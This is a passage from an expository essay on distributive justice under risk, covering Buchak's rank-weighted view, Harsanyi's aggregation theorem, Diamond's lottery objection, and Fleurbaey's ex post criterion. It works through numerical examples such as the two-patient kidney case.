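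Buchak supports this by asking what one could say to the acquaintance afterwards. If he had a pulled muscle and the heat left him in agony, answering that heat would have cured a spasm would sound irresponsible. But if he had a spasm and the ice did nothing, one could reasonably answer that heat might have caused him agony. Worse outcomes need stronger justification, but missing out on a good outcome also needs some, so the rule should be less extreme than maximin.

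Behind the veil, everyone then has the same cautious attitude, and all choose the same rank-weighted rule for society. The rule gives some weight to everyone's interests but more to those of worse-off people. Better-off people could reasonably accept losing 20 units so that others gain 10, but perhaps not 2,000 for the same gain. Buchak calls the view relative prioritarianism, because a person's priority depends on their place in the ranking rather than on how badly off they are in absolute terms.

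The argument does not establish how cautious a reasonable person can be. The function p² is only an illustration. With r(p) = p^1.5, Q is worth 6.44 and ranks above P. The choice depends on whether the weight given to an 80% chance is above or below two-thirds, and Buchak doubts that anyone can draw a precise line around reasonable attitudes. We also could not just use the attitudes of typical people, because economists and psychologists commonly find that people give too much weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes. Behind the veil, that attitude would favour the richest people as well as the poorest.

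### When the results of a policy are uncertain

Buchak considers only policies whose distributions are known in advance, but most real policies could have any of several results. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, extends her argument to these policies and finds that it fails.

Nebel's cases involve two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. Both have the cautious risk attitude p², so each gives their worse outcome a weight of 3/4 and their better outcome a weight of 1/4. The social rule likewise gives the worse-off person a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person a weight of 1/4.

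| Policy | Utilities of Cat and Dan in state 1 | Utilities of Cat and Dan in state 2 | Value of the policy to Cat and to Dan | Value of the distribution in state 1 and in state 2 | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 29, 39 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

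One way to evaluate a policy is to value the distribution in each state, then apply the cautious weights to the two values. C is worth 32 in both states. D is worth 29 in one and 39 in the other, for a weighted value of 31.5, so this method ranks C above D. But Cat and Dan both prefer D. D has a risk that C lacks, but that risk doesn't reduce either person's chance of doing well.

Society can also reverse the order, first working out what each policy is worth to each person and then giving more weight to the person with the worse prospects. E is worth 32 to both people. D is worth 39 to Cat and 29 to Dan, which comes to 31.5 after weighting, so E ranks higher. Yet D leads to a better distribution than E whichever state is the real one.

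According to Nebel, Buchak's veil requires a chooser who might be Cat or Dan, in state 1 or state 2, to rank all four equally likely possibilities at once, instead of using either method above. From worst to best, their weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. This method correctly ranks D above both C and E. But it also ranks F above C, although C has the better distribution in both states, and above E, although both Cat and Dan prefer E.

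The chooser behind the veil knows the four numbers but ignores who gets which number in which state. C and E contain the same four numbers, so the chooser treats them as identical. Harsanyi's observer ignores this information too, but it does no harm, because the average of all four numbers is the same whether one averages over people first or over states first. Under Buchak's rule the order matters, because a number's weight depends on the numbers it is ranked with. Nebel proves that a similar conflict affects any theory that combines the veil with weights of this kind.

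Some egalitarians would accept a choice even when everyone prefers the alternative, because they think inequality is bad in itself. Buchak cannot easily give that answer, because she denies that inequality is bad in itself and wants to justify a policy to each person. Nebel concludes only that the veil is a poor argument for rank-weighted rules, not that the rules are false. I think that is right, but it doesn't affect Buchak's view about how to choose for a stranger.

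*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman 2025) objects to an earlier step, the assumption that each chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. To apply this assumption to Rawls's question about the basic institutions of society, the choosers would have to know how many people will occupy each social position under every principle they consider. Under average utilitarianism, those numbers depend on what wages would attract enough firefighters, doctors and teachers. Those wages depend on how much each person values leisure and how envious people are. Weithman conjectures that nobody could know this in advance.

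In a 2023 article that Weithman discusses, Buchak asks what would follow if people behind the veil could know what share of the population would be in each class. Suppose we discovered that certain institutions always put 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. She sees no reason for the veil to hide this, since knowing it would not tempt anyone to favour themselves. Weithman answers that any such regularity would hold only under particular economic, cultural and technological conditions, and that fundamental principles of justice should not rest on information of that kind. He allows that Buchak's rule may suit other distributive questions. His objection has little force in a case like P and Q, where the chooser already knows how many people get each score.

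### One person's risk and another person's loss

Rawls's more general complaint was that utilitarianism takes a principle of choice that suits one person and applies it to a whole society. He thought it therefore fails to take the distinction between persons seriously.

Suppose a patient has an even chance of developing a severe illness, which would leave her at 20 points, or a mild one, which would leave her at 70. She must choose between two drugs before she knows which illness she will have. One adds 10 points if the illness is severe, the other adds 12 if it is mild, and neither helps with the other illness. Their expected benefits are 5 and 6. If the points are her own von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already include her attitude to risk, so she prefers the drug for the mild illness. Now suppose there are two patients, one at 20 and one at 70, and a doctor can treat only one of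 them. The numbers are the same, but many people would now help the patient at 20. The single patient accepted a possible loss for the sake of her own possible gain, whereas if the doctor treats the milder illness, the sicker patient goes without 10 points and somebody else gets the benefit.

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve drew attention to this change of judgment in 2009 and called it "the shift". They explain that two people have competing claims, while a single patient competes with no one, and that a person's claim is stronger if they are worse off than the others affected. Buchak cites some evidence that people judge this way. In a study by the health economist Erik Nord, people who evaluated distributions of health gave the interests of the worst off about five times the weight of those of the best off, but most were far less cautious about their own health. She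 warns that the comparison is imprecise, because the researchers measured attitudes to risk by assuming that people maximise expected utility.

Buchak thinks her theory can explain the shift. On her view, individuals may take whatever reasonable risks they like with their own lives, and most are less cautious than the most cautious reasonable person. A society must adopt that person's attitude when it distributes benefits, so it must be more cautious about inequality than most people are about risks to themselves. This explanation implies that a doctor who knows nothing about a single patient's attitude to risk should be exactly as cautious as a doctor who must choose between two patients. Anyone who thinks the second doctor has an additional reason to help the sicker patient, because only the second doctor's choice makes one person lose for another's benefit, will find the explanation incomplete.

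A utilitarian can reply that the doctor imposes a loss either way. If the sicker patient gets the drug, the other patient forgoes 12 points and receives nothing in return. Because they are separate people, the gain to one does not compensate the other, but this does not show which of them should go without.

Another reply, based on Harsanyi's argument, is that before either patient knew which illness they would have, both would have wanted the doctor to treat the milder one, since that gives each an expected gain of 6 points rather than 5. A doctor who treats the severe illness instead overrides what both would have wanted. This reply is strong if the patients really did face the same risk, but weaker if one of them has had the severe illness since birth, because that patient never had a chance of the milder illness and never agreed to the gamble.

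## Whether tossing a coin makes an unequal outcome fairer

A patient who goes without treatment may have less to complain about if they had a real chance of getting it. Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, his 1955 aggregation theorem, gives no weight to such chances, and Diamond objected to it in 1967 for that reason.

### The aggregation theorem

The theorem assumes that each individual ranks prospects by their expected utility, and that the moral ranking for the whole society also obeys expected utility theory. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the morally better prospect is always the one with the larger weighted sum of individual utilities.

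Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people, Ann and Bob, who divide some fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. The moral scale runs from 0, when both have coconuts, to 1, when both have bananas. The problem is to find the moral score x of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

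In one coin toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By the Pareto principle, the tosses are equally good, so their expected moral scores are equal. The first toss has an expected score of x/2. The expected score of the second is half the score of an apple for Ann alone plus half the score of a strawberry for Bob alone. So x is the sum of those two scores.

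As long as Bob has a coconut whatever happens, the Pareto principle makes the moral ranking match Ann's ranking. An apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana, so its moral score is 0.6w, where w is the score of a banana for Ann alone. Likewise, the strawberry's score is 0.8v, where v is the score of a banana for Bob alone. Hence x = 0.6w + 0.8v, a weighted sum of the two utilities. If w and v are both 0.5, x is 0.7.

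This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. By then others had proved the theorem without that assumption, though without it the weights are not unique.

The theorem also ties aversion to inequality to aversion to risk. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, each person is averse to gambling with well-being, and a planner who gives everyone's utility equal weight is averse to inequality in well-being to the same degree. If utility rises in a straight line with well-being, people are not averse to risk and the planner is not averse to inequality. Diamond's case is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind this link.

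### One kidney and two patients

Diamond imagined two people with equal claims to a good that cannot be divided. *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Borah, 2019) uses a version in which the good is a kidney. Suppose the patients are Ann and Bob, and each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the hospital gives the kidney to Ann outright, the utilities add up to 1 + 0 = 1. If it tosses a fair coin, the expected utilities add up to ½ + ½ = 1. Harsanyi's sum is the same in both cases, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

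The independence axiom forces the hospital to be indifferent between giving Ann the kidney outright and tossing a coin for it. Let (1, 0) be the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney and (0, 1) the one in which Bob does. The hospital is indifferent between these outcomes because the patients have equal claims. By the axiom, it must stay indifferent if each outcome is mixed half and half with the same option, which can be (1, 0) itself. Mixing (1, 0) with itself changes nothing, so Ann still gets the kidney for certain. Mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) produces the coin toss, so the toss must be exactly as good as giving Ann the kidney.

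The Pareto principle plays no part in this step, since Ann does better if she gets the kidney outright and Bob does better with the toss. Diamond could therefore accept both the principle and expected utility theory for individuals while rejecting the independence axiom for society. The dispute is also about more than how to break ties, because someone who strictly prefers the toss should be willing to give up a little for it, perhaps by accepting a delay that makes the transplant slightly less likely to succeed. A planner who follows Harsanyi's sum would not accept any such loss for the sake of a toss.

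Governments have used lotteries to allocate military service, public housing and school places. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recalls the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, since this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A utilitarian can accept the point about partiality, because prejudiced or corrupt officials do harm. So Diamond's objection has to hold even when the official is impartial and everybody knows it.

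### The lottery of birth

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted whether lotteries make anything fairer. Even if they did, he argued, holding one would be unnecessary, because what he called "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual. Suppose one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in eye color. If the law drafts the one with green eyes, genetic chance has already determined who goes. Harsanyi asked why a lottery run by bureaucrats should be any fairer than that one.

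He also argued that the belief that lotteries improve fairness has absurd consequences. It implies that a government that could reshuffle everyone's genes at random should do so, but hardly anyone thinks this would be an improvement.

Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but explain the judgment differently. Before birth, they suggest, everyone had an equal claim to the best genes and a random allocation was fair. Once it has taken place, the claims are no longer equal, so a second draw adds nothing and may even make matters worse. They then turn a similar example against Harsanyi. Imagine that surgeons can transplant organs without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, the state could draw a healthy person by lot and force the two to exchange kidneys. A planner who cares only about the sum of utilities has no reason to object, whereas Epstein and Segal's planner does, because the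 two people's claims to the healthy kidney are not equal. (In practice the utilitarian could also point to the fear that such a policy would cause.)

Epstein and Segal's answer is less decisive about the draft, because their theory does not determine the date from which past chances count. If society is now indifferent about which of the two people goes to war, a lottery is better than drafting the one with green eyes. But if the genetic lottery counts as having given both a fair chance, society is no longer indifferent and should let that lottery's result stand. Much of the disagreement between Harsanyi and Diamond is about which date to use.

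### Real chances and accidents of birth

Grant and colleagues express the disagreement in terms of the impartial observer. They call the identity lottery an accident of birth and the outcome lottery a life chance, and they use tables of four cases to show the difference. The fractions below are the probabilities of each combination, and the last column gives the observer's value when φ is the square root.

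| Case | Observer is Ann, Ann gets the kidney | Observer is Ann, Bob gets it | Observer is Bob, Ann gets it | Observer is Bob, Bob gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The hospital gives it to Ann | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0.50 |
| (b) The hospital tosses a coin | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0.71 |
| (c) A toss, faced as Ann | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (d) A toss, faced as Bob | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.71 |

The observer has a half chance of getting the kidney in all four cases, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between them. But in case (a) the observer can get the kidney only by being born as Ann.

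The values come from Grant and colleagues' formula, V = Σ zᵢφᵢ(Uᵢ(ℓ)). The observer averages over each person's real chances, applies φ, and then averages over identities. In case (a), Ann has an expected utility of 1 and Bob has 0, so the value is ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5. In case (b), each has an expected utility of ½, so the value is √½, or about 0.71. Any strictly concave φ gives the same ranking, because its value at ½ is higher than the average of its values at 0 and 1.

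The paper also proves the converse, using a condition called preference for life chances. The condition applies when an observer is indifferent between facing identity lottery z with outcome lottery ℓ′ and facing z′ with ℓ. It requires that, at any odds, keeping z and randomising between ℓ and ℓ′ be at least as good as keeping ℓ and randomising between z and z′. In the kidney example, let z be the certainty of being Ann and z′ the certainty of being Bob, and let ℓ give the kidney to Ann and ℓ′ to Bob. The condition applies because being Ann when Bob gets the kidney is as bad as being Bob when Ann gets it. Randomising the outcome produces case (c) and randomising the identity produces case (a), so the condition ranks (c) at least as high as (a).

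An observer who uses the formula satisfies this condition in every case if and only if every φ is concave. To see why the condition requires concavity, suppose Ann prefers ℓ to ℓ′. Grant and colleagues assume that people never all agree about two lotteries, so someone else, say Bob, prefers ℓ′. In the simplest case, being Bob under ℓ is no better than being Ann under ℓ′, so some mixture of being Ann and being Bob under ℓ is exactly as good as being Ann under ℓ′. The condition then implies that if Ann faces a real gamble between ℓ and ℓ′, the observer values it at least as much as the probability-weighted average of the values of being Ann under each, which is what it means for Ann's φ to be concave. The other cases take more steps but use the same idea.

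If the observer is always indifferent between the two kinds of chance, every φ must be a straight line, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Harsanyi never stated this indifference as an assumption, but it follows because he applied the independence axiom to both kinds of lottery together. As Grant and colleagues put it, such an observer must ignore both fairness and people's different attitudes to risk.

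A concave φ makes the observer averse to inequality in people's expected utilities, so a fair draw can change the choice between P and Q. Suppose the scores are the utilities of ten people, and φ is again the square root. If everyone knows in advance which two people will get a 0 under Q, P is better, as before, by 2.45 to 2.4. But if a fair draw decides who gets the zeros, each person has an expected utility of 7.2, and Q is better than P because it is now worth √7.2, or 2.68. Harsanyi's observer values Q at 7.2 with or without the draw.

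### When people dislike the toss

Cases (c) and (d) differ only in who faces the risk, and Grant and colleagues complain that Harsanyi's observer cannot care about that. They make the complaint more precise with an example in which a good can be divided. Suppose the observer thinks that any given share is equally good for Ann and for Bob. Ann values a fair coin toss for all or nothing as much as a certain half of the good, while Bob values it only as much as a certain third. If the observer respects their preferences, facing the toss as Ann is like having a half, and facing it as Bob is like having a third. The observer must therefore prefer to face it as Ann, so Ann and Bob cannot have the same φ.

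Impartiality alone doesn't favour the coin, because respect for people's attitudes to risk can count against lotteries. If everyone hates risk and the observer hardly minds not knowing who they will be, φ may be convex. With φ(u) = u², the toss is worth 0.25 and giving Ann the kidney outright is worth 0.5. Such an observer would like most uncertainty to be over by the time people are born, so that they know their fates instead of living with the risk. Grant and colleagues call this observer an ex ante anti-egalitarian.

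Grant and colleagues point out that even if all observers knew exactly how well off each person would be under every policy, they could still disagree about whether a real lottery is better than an accident of birth.

### Unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome kept the independence axiom and changed the description of the outcomes. If the hospital gives Ann the kidney outright, Bob goes without it and is also treated unfairly, which he isn't if he loses a coin toss. Since these outcomes differ, the toss is no longer a mixture of (0, 1) with the outcome in which Ann simply receives the kidney, and the axiom doesn't require indifference between tossing a coin and giving her the kidney outright. Suppose the unfairness lowers Bob's utility by 0.2. The utilities then add up to 0.8 if the hospital gives Ann the kidney outright and to 1 if it tosses a coin, so the toss is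 better even by Harsanyi's sum.

One worry is that people could excuse any violation of the axiom by describing the outcomes more finely. Broome answered that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. That seems right for the kidney case, but it means that we cannot use the axiom to test whether the hospital's preference is rational, because we must first decide whether unfairness matters.

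The finer descriptions also create a problem for the proof of the aggregation theorem, which assumes that outcomes can be combined freely across people and given any probability. "Losing a fair toss to Ann" cannot be Bob's outcome if Ann loses too, and nobody can be certain to win a fair toss. Broome's proposal therefore defends Harsanyi's formula against Diamond's case but makes the simple argument for it harder to use.

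It is also unclear who bears the loss of 0.2. If Bob never learns how the hospital decided, he doesn't feel slighted. A defender of the proposal has to say either that unfair treatment is bad for Bob anyway, or that it makes the outcome worse without being bad for anyone. In the second case, the value of an outcome is no longer just the sum of individual utilities.

Borah looks instead to the patients' preferences. A patient who could have the kidney for certain may prefer a lottery that gives him a 90% chance and the other patient a 10% chance, because it shares the opportunity. This preference violates the independence axiom, so standard expected utility theory cannot represent it. Borah shows how to separate such a patient's attitude to risk from his concern for a fair procedure, and how to include both in a social ranking, with or without a concave φ. A planner who tosses a coin then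 respects the patients' own values and doesn't impose an outside idea of fairness. But Borah's approach gives no reason for a toss if both patients are purely selfish, and Diamond's objection seems just as strong in that case.

### Replacing the independence axiom

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility theory for individuals and the Pareto principle, but replace independence at the level of society with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. If society is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a mixture of them and the same mixture with the odds reversed. For example, if society is indifferent between favouring Ann and favouring Bob, a draw that gives Ann a one-third chance and Bob two-thirds is as good as one with those chances swapped. The second condition, randomisation preference, contradicts independence. If society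 is indifferent between two options, but at least one person prefers the first and at least one prefers the second, an even toss between them must be strictly better than either.

Together with continuity, these conditions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities, up to rescaling that preserves the ranking. Quadratic functions satisfy mixture symmetry because reversing the odds between two options changes the function's value in proportion to the difference between the options' values, which is zero when society is indifferent between them.

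For two people, a simple function of this kind is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = 0.5, giving Ann the kidney is worth 0.5 and the toss is worth 0.75. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options as Harsanyi's sum does.

When extended to more people, the function ranks options by the square of average utility, minus K times the variance of people's expected utilities, where K depends on λ and the size of the population. For ten people, K is at most 1/9. Even if everyone knows who will get the zeros, Q scores at least 51.84 − 12.96/9 = 50.4, compared with 36 for P. So this version favours lotteries but is only mildly averse to inequality, and it always ranks Q above P. Quadratic functions with other terms can behave differently.

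Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the conflict with independence does not depend on indivisible goods or equal claims. Suppose someone would rather keep $8 and give another person $5 than have $7 each. Now suppose a coin is tossed, and if it lands heads, the first person gets $1,000 and the other gets nothing. The first person may then prefer $7 each if it lands tails, because the other has already borne the risk of a very unequal result. The independence axiom forbids this change of preference, since the result for heads is the same whichever split is chosen for tails.

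The result affects most models that economists use to study fairness. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, for example, people dislike having less than others and, to a smaller degree, having more. If researchers apply the model to lotteries by taking the expected utility of the final payments, it cannot represent concern about fair chances. If they instead put each person's expected payment into the model, it can represent that concern but no longer accounts for how equal the final payments are.

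Fudenberg and Levine prove another impossibility result about that second concern. Suppose one coin toss gives two people $1 each or nothing each, and another gives $1 to one of them and nothing to the other. If the person choosing between the tosses is one of the two and cares about final equality, they may prefer the first. But this leads to a contradiction if the chooser's preferences about their own risks never depend on what the other person gets, and if it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which result. Say the other person wins on heads in both tosses, while the chooser wins on heads in the first and on tails in the second. Preferring the first toss then means preferring to win on heads. The chooser must still prefer heads when the other person wins on tails, which means preferring the unequal toss to the equal one. Grant and colleagues' formula can't capture a preference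 for the equal toss because it depends only on each person's expected utility. A rule can include both concerns by taking a weighted average of the two ways of extending Fehr and Schmidt's model, but people's preferences about their own risks then depend on what happens to others.

### What half a chance is worth

So far the individuals have mostly obeyed expected utility theory, which makes a half chance of the kidney worth half as much as the kidney itself. A planner who simply adds up the values of people's prospects will prefer the toss if the half chance is worth more than that, and will prefer to give the kidney outright if it is worth less.

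Suppose a planner can give $100 to Ann or toss a coin between her and Bob, and each of them considers an even chance of $100 as good as $40 for certain. By the Pareto principle, the toss is as good as giving them $40 each. If the planner thinks that $100 for one and nothing for the other is only as good as $30 each, the toss is better. If the planner's figure is $45 instead, it is better to give Ann the money. So tossing a coin is better when the equally distributed equivalent (the planner's $30 or $45) is lower than the certainty equivalent (Ann and Bob's $40), which means that the planner is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the two figures are equal, so his planner is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ann the money.

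A planner has less reason to toss a coin when the patients are cautious about risk. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², a half chance of the kidney is worth a quarter as much as the kidney itself. Two half chances therefore add up to 0.5, while giving Ann the kidney outright adds up to 1. If the planner applies the same cautious weights to inequality between people, both options are worth 0.25, and the planner is again indifferent. To favour the toss, the planner would have to be more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk, and the theory of individual caution gives no reason for this.

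Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that chances are goods in their own right and have diminishing marginal value, so the first half chance is worth more than the second. If half a chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney, tossing a coin between two people produces 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving it to one of them outright, so even a planner who only adds up value would toss the coin.

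They support this idea with thought experiments, going back to Daniel Ellsberg, in which people betting on the colour of a ball prefer an urn they know is half red to one whose proportions they don't know. With the unknown urn, the real chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. If chances have diminishing marginal value, being sure of a half chance is better than an even gamble between no chance and a sure win. The same assumption therefore explains the preference for both known odds and a fair toss. But it doesn't always favour equal chances. If the marginal value of a chance falls at different rates for Ann and Bob, total value may be highest when one has a better chance than the other. A planner who wants the toss to be fair would still need a separate commitment to equality.

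### The parent who might toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a parent who has one treat for two children. The parent is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss. Her brother points out that the parent prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and he asks for another toss. If the parent agrees, the next loser can make the same request, and nobody ever gets the treat.

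The brother's argument rests on the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this principle consequentialism, but it is different from the moral theory of that name. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that someone who rejects the independence axiom, accepts this principle and judges plans only by their possible final results will abandon plans that seemed best at the start. A sophisticated chooser can foresee this and avoid such plans, while a resolute chooser makes the plan and sticks to it.

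But the parent can answer that the brother has had his chance. Another toss would also spoil the equality that justified the first one. If the parent tosses again only when the daughter wins, her overall chance falls to a quarter and her brother's rises to three-quarters. One of Epstein and Segal's quadratic functions measures welfare as the product of the children's overall chances. By that measure, the original plan scores ½ × ½ = 0.25, and the extra toss lowers the score to ¼ × ¾ ≈ 0.19. A parent who remembers the first toss therefore has a reason not to repeat it.

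Epstein and Segal apply the same reasoning to a harder case. A planner has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to divide between two people. The health adds 10 to a person's utility, a first unit of money adds 2, and a second adds 1. If the planner maximises the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. After the toss, the winner would have 12 and the loser 2. A planner who ignored the toss would now give the loser both units of money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Epstein and Segal's planner instead averages each person's utility with the utility that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. This planner keeps to the plan, because keeping to it gives 7 × 7 = 49 and changing it gives 6 × 7.5 = 45.

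This planner is consistent, but the loser has to accept less because of a good result that never happened. That is easier to defend when the loser knew about the toss and the plan beforehand. People who care about equality in the final results may still want to give the loser the extra money.

Harsanyi could also use the parent's answer. If a past chance can reduce the brother's claim to the treat, perhaps the lottery of birth reduces Bob's claim to the kidney. But the brother already existed when the parent tossed the coin, and he could have won. Before Bob was born there was nobody who might have become Ann, unless we take the impartial observer's identity lottery to be more than a thought experiment. This is a good reason to treat real chances differently from accidents of birth, but it does not show that every past chance counts. Someone who lost a fair draw for a house ten years ago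 may reasonably expect to be included in the next one.

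## Equality of final results and the preferences it overrides

When two families enter a fair draw for a house, one still ends up without it. Someone who cares about how people end up, as well as about their chances, may wish there had been an alternative to the draw. The three prospects below separate these two concerns. The two states are equally likely, and the numbers are utilities.

| Prospect | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Expected sum of utilities | Equality of prospects | Expected equally distributed equivalent | Expected sum of square roots |
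|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Toss | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shared fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last three rules all use the square root, but at different points. Equality of prospects first calculates each person's expected utility, then takes the equally distributed equivalent, so it ranks the toss and the shared fate equally, above the fixed prospect. The next rule takes the equivalent within each state, then averages over states. The toss leads to utilities of 1 and 0 whichever way the coin lands, so its equivalent is always (½√1 + ½√0)² = 0.25. The shared fate has an equivalent of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5.

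*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) draws the same contrast, between the longest expected journey and the expected longest journey, in deciding where to place facilities. Suppose two people live 10 kilometres apart and need a clinic. If a coin toss decides whose street gets it, each has an expected journey of 5 kilometres, the same as if the clinic were halfway between them, but one of them always ends up with a 10-kilometre journey.

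The last column shows a prioritarian rule, under which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, however others fare. This rule gives the toss and the shared fate the same value. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the total is ½√1 + ½√0 for Ann plus the same amount for Bob, whether or not they win together. The third rule does depend on whether they win together, because it squares the average root within each state before averaging over states.

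### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, derives the third rule from three conditions. The first is dominance: if one prospect leads to at least as good a distribution as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. Under the second, making everyone better off is an improvement when there is no risk. Under the third, if all people have the same utility as each other in every state, the prospect with the higher expected utility is better.

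The second condition, together with continuity, gives every distribution an equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, replacing the distribution in each state with its equivalent does not change the value of the prospect. Everyone then has the same outcome in each state, so the third condition requires comparing expected values. The argument need not assume from the start that the evaluator obeys expected utility theory, because the expected value comes from the individuals' own preferences.

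Harsanyi's average meets all three conditions, with the average as the equivalent. The expected sum of square roots fails the third because it counts people's risk aversion twice. It gives 0.4 each for certain a score of 1.26 and the shared fate a score of 1, although Ann and Bob both prefer the shared fate and neither option can produce inequality.

Equality of prospects fails dominance. Fleurbaey imagines a climate change that will benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or the reverse. Suppose everyone has a utility of 4 without the change, and with it one half of the world will have 9 and the other half 0, with each half equally likely to lose. Everyone's expected utility is then 4.5, so a rule that looks only at prospects counts the change as an improvement. But an evaluator who averages the square roots of people's utilities knows that, whichever half loses, the final distribution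 will be only as good as everyone having 2.25, which is worse than the 4 they have without the change.

Fleurbaey's criterion ranks the toss no higher than the fixed prospect, so Diamond's objection seems to apply to it. Fleurbaey sets the objection aside by assuming, as Broome did, that the utilities already include any unfairness.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

The criterion can reject a gamble that everyone wants. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, two people can either have 400 units of well-being each or take a gamble that gives 900 to one of them at random and 0 to the other. Both expect 450 from the gamble and prefer it, but the criterion rejects it because 900 and 0 have a square-root equivalent of only 225. The same conflict can arise when both options are gambles. Mongin and Pivato compare a toss that gives one person 81 and the other 9 with a toss that gives one 64 and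 the other 25. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, but the criterion favors the second because the equivalents are 36 and 42.25.

Adler and Sanchirico prove that every social welfare function that favours equality produces the conflict in some case, if the policymaker maximises its expected value. The conflict persists even if the government can make winners compensate losers and people can insure themselves freely. They accept it because they think the Pareto principle is compelling only for final results. Whichever way the coin lands, one person does better with the gamble and the other with 400, so choosing 400 each never turns out worse for both. They also assume that only well-being matters, so they do not count autonomy or majority rule as reasons in their own right. Anyone who values consent for its own sake can object to this assumption.

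Fleurbaey argues that the two people agree to the gamble only because neither knows who will win. If they knew, one would want the gamble and the other would not. The evaluator doesn't know who will lose either, but does know that somebody will, and how badly. An impartial evaluator needs to know nothing more, so it would be odd to defer to an agreement that would end as soon as the people learned who would win.

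Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, turn this into an argument about rationality. Two children will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them, and she can make only one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, a utility of 0.8 each. The second gives one child perfect sight, a utility of 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one who gets perfect sight, so the second medicine gives each a higher expected utility, 0.825. But if Teresa knew which child would do worse with the second medicine, she would choose the first for that child's sake. Since she would do so whichever child it was, she should choose the first medicine now.

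This argument assumes that Teresa would be right to choose equality if she knew who would lose. A utilitarian would disagree, because 1 + 0.65 is more than 0.8 + 0.8. Even the square-root rule favours the second medicine, whose equivalent is 0.816, and the Atkinson family favours the first only when ε is above about 1.3. The argument therefore does not refute utilitarians, but it shows that people who would sacrifice some total well-being for equality under certainty should sometimes do the same under risk, even against everyone's wishes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve add that it does not apply when only one person is affected or when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, because full information might then favour either option.

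The US Preventive Services Task Force faced a similar choice in 2009. It recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who were among the worst off.

The conflict weakens when the same people face many separate gambles. Suppose Adler and Sanchirico's two people face their choice a hundred times, with a new toss each time. If they always gamble, each can expect a total of about 45,000 units and will usually end up within a few thousand of that. Always taking the safe option gives each of them 40,000. The square-root equivalent of the whole series is close to 44,900, so the series passes the criterion even though each gamble taken alone fails it. A policymaker who judges every decision separately may therefore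 give up a great deal to prevent inequalities that would mostly have cancelled out.

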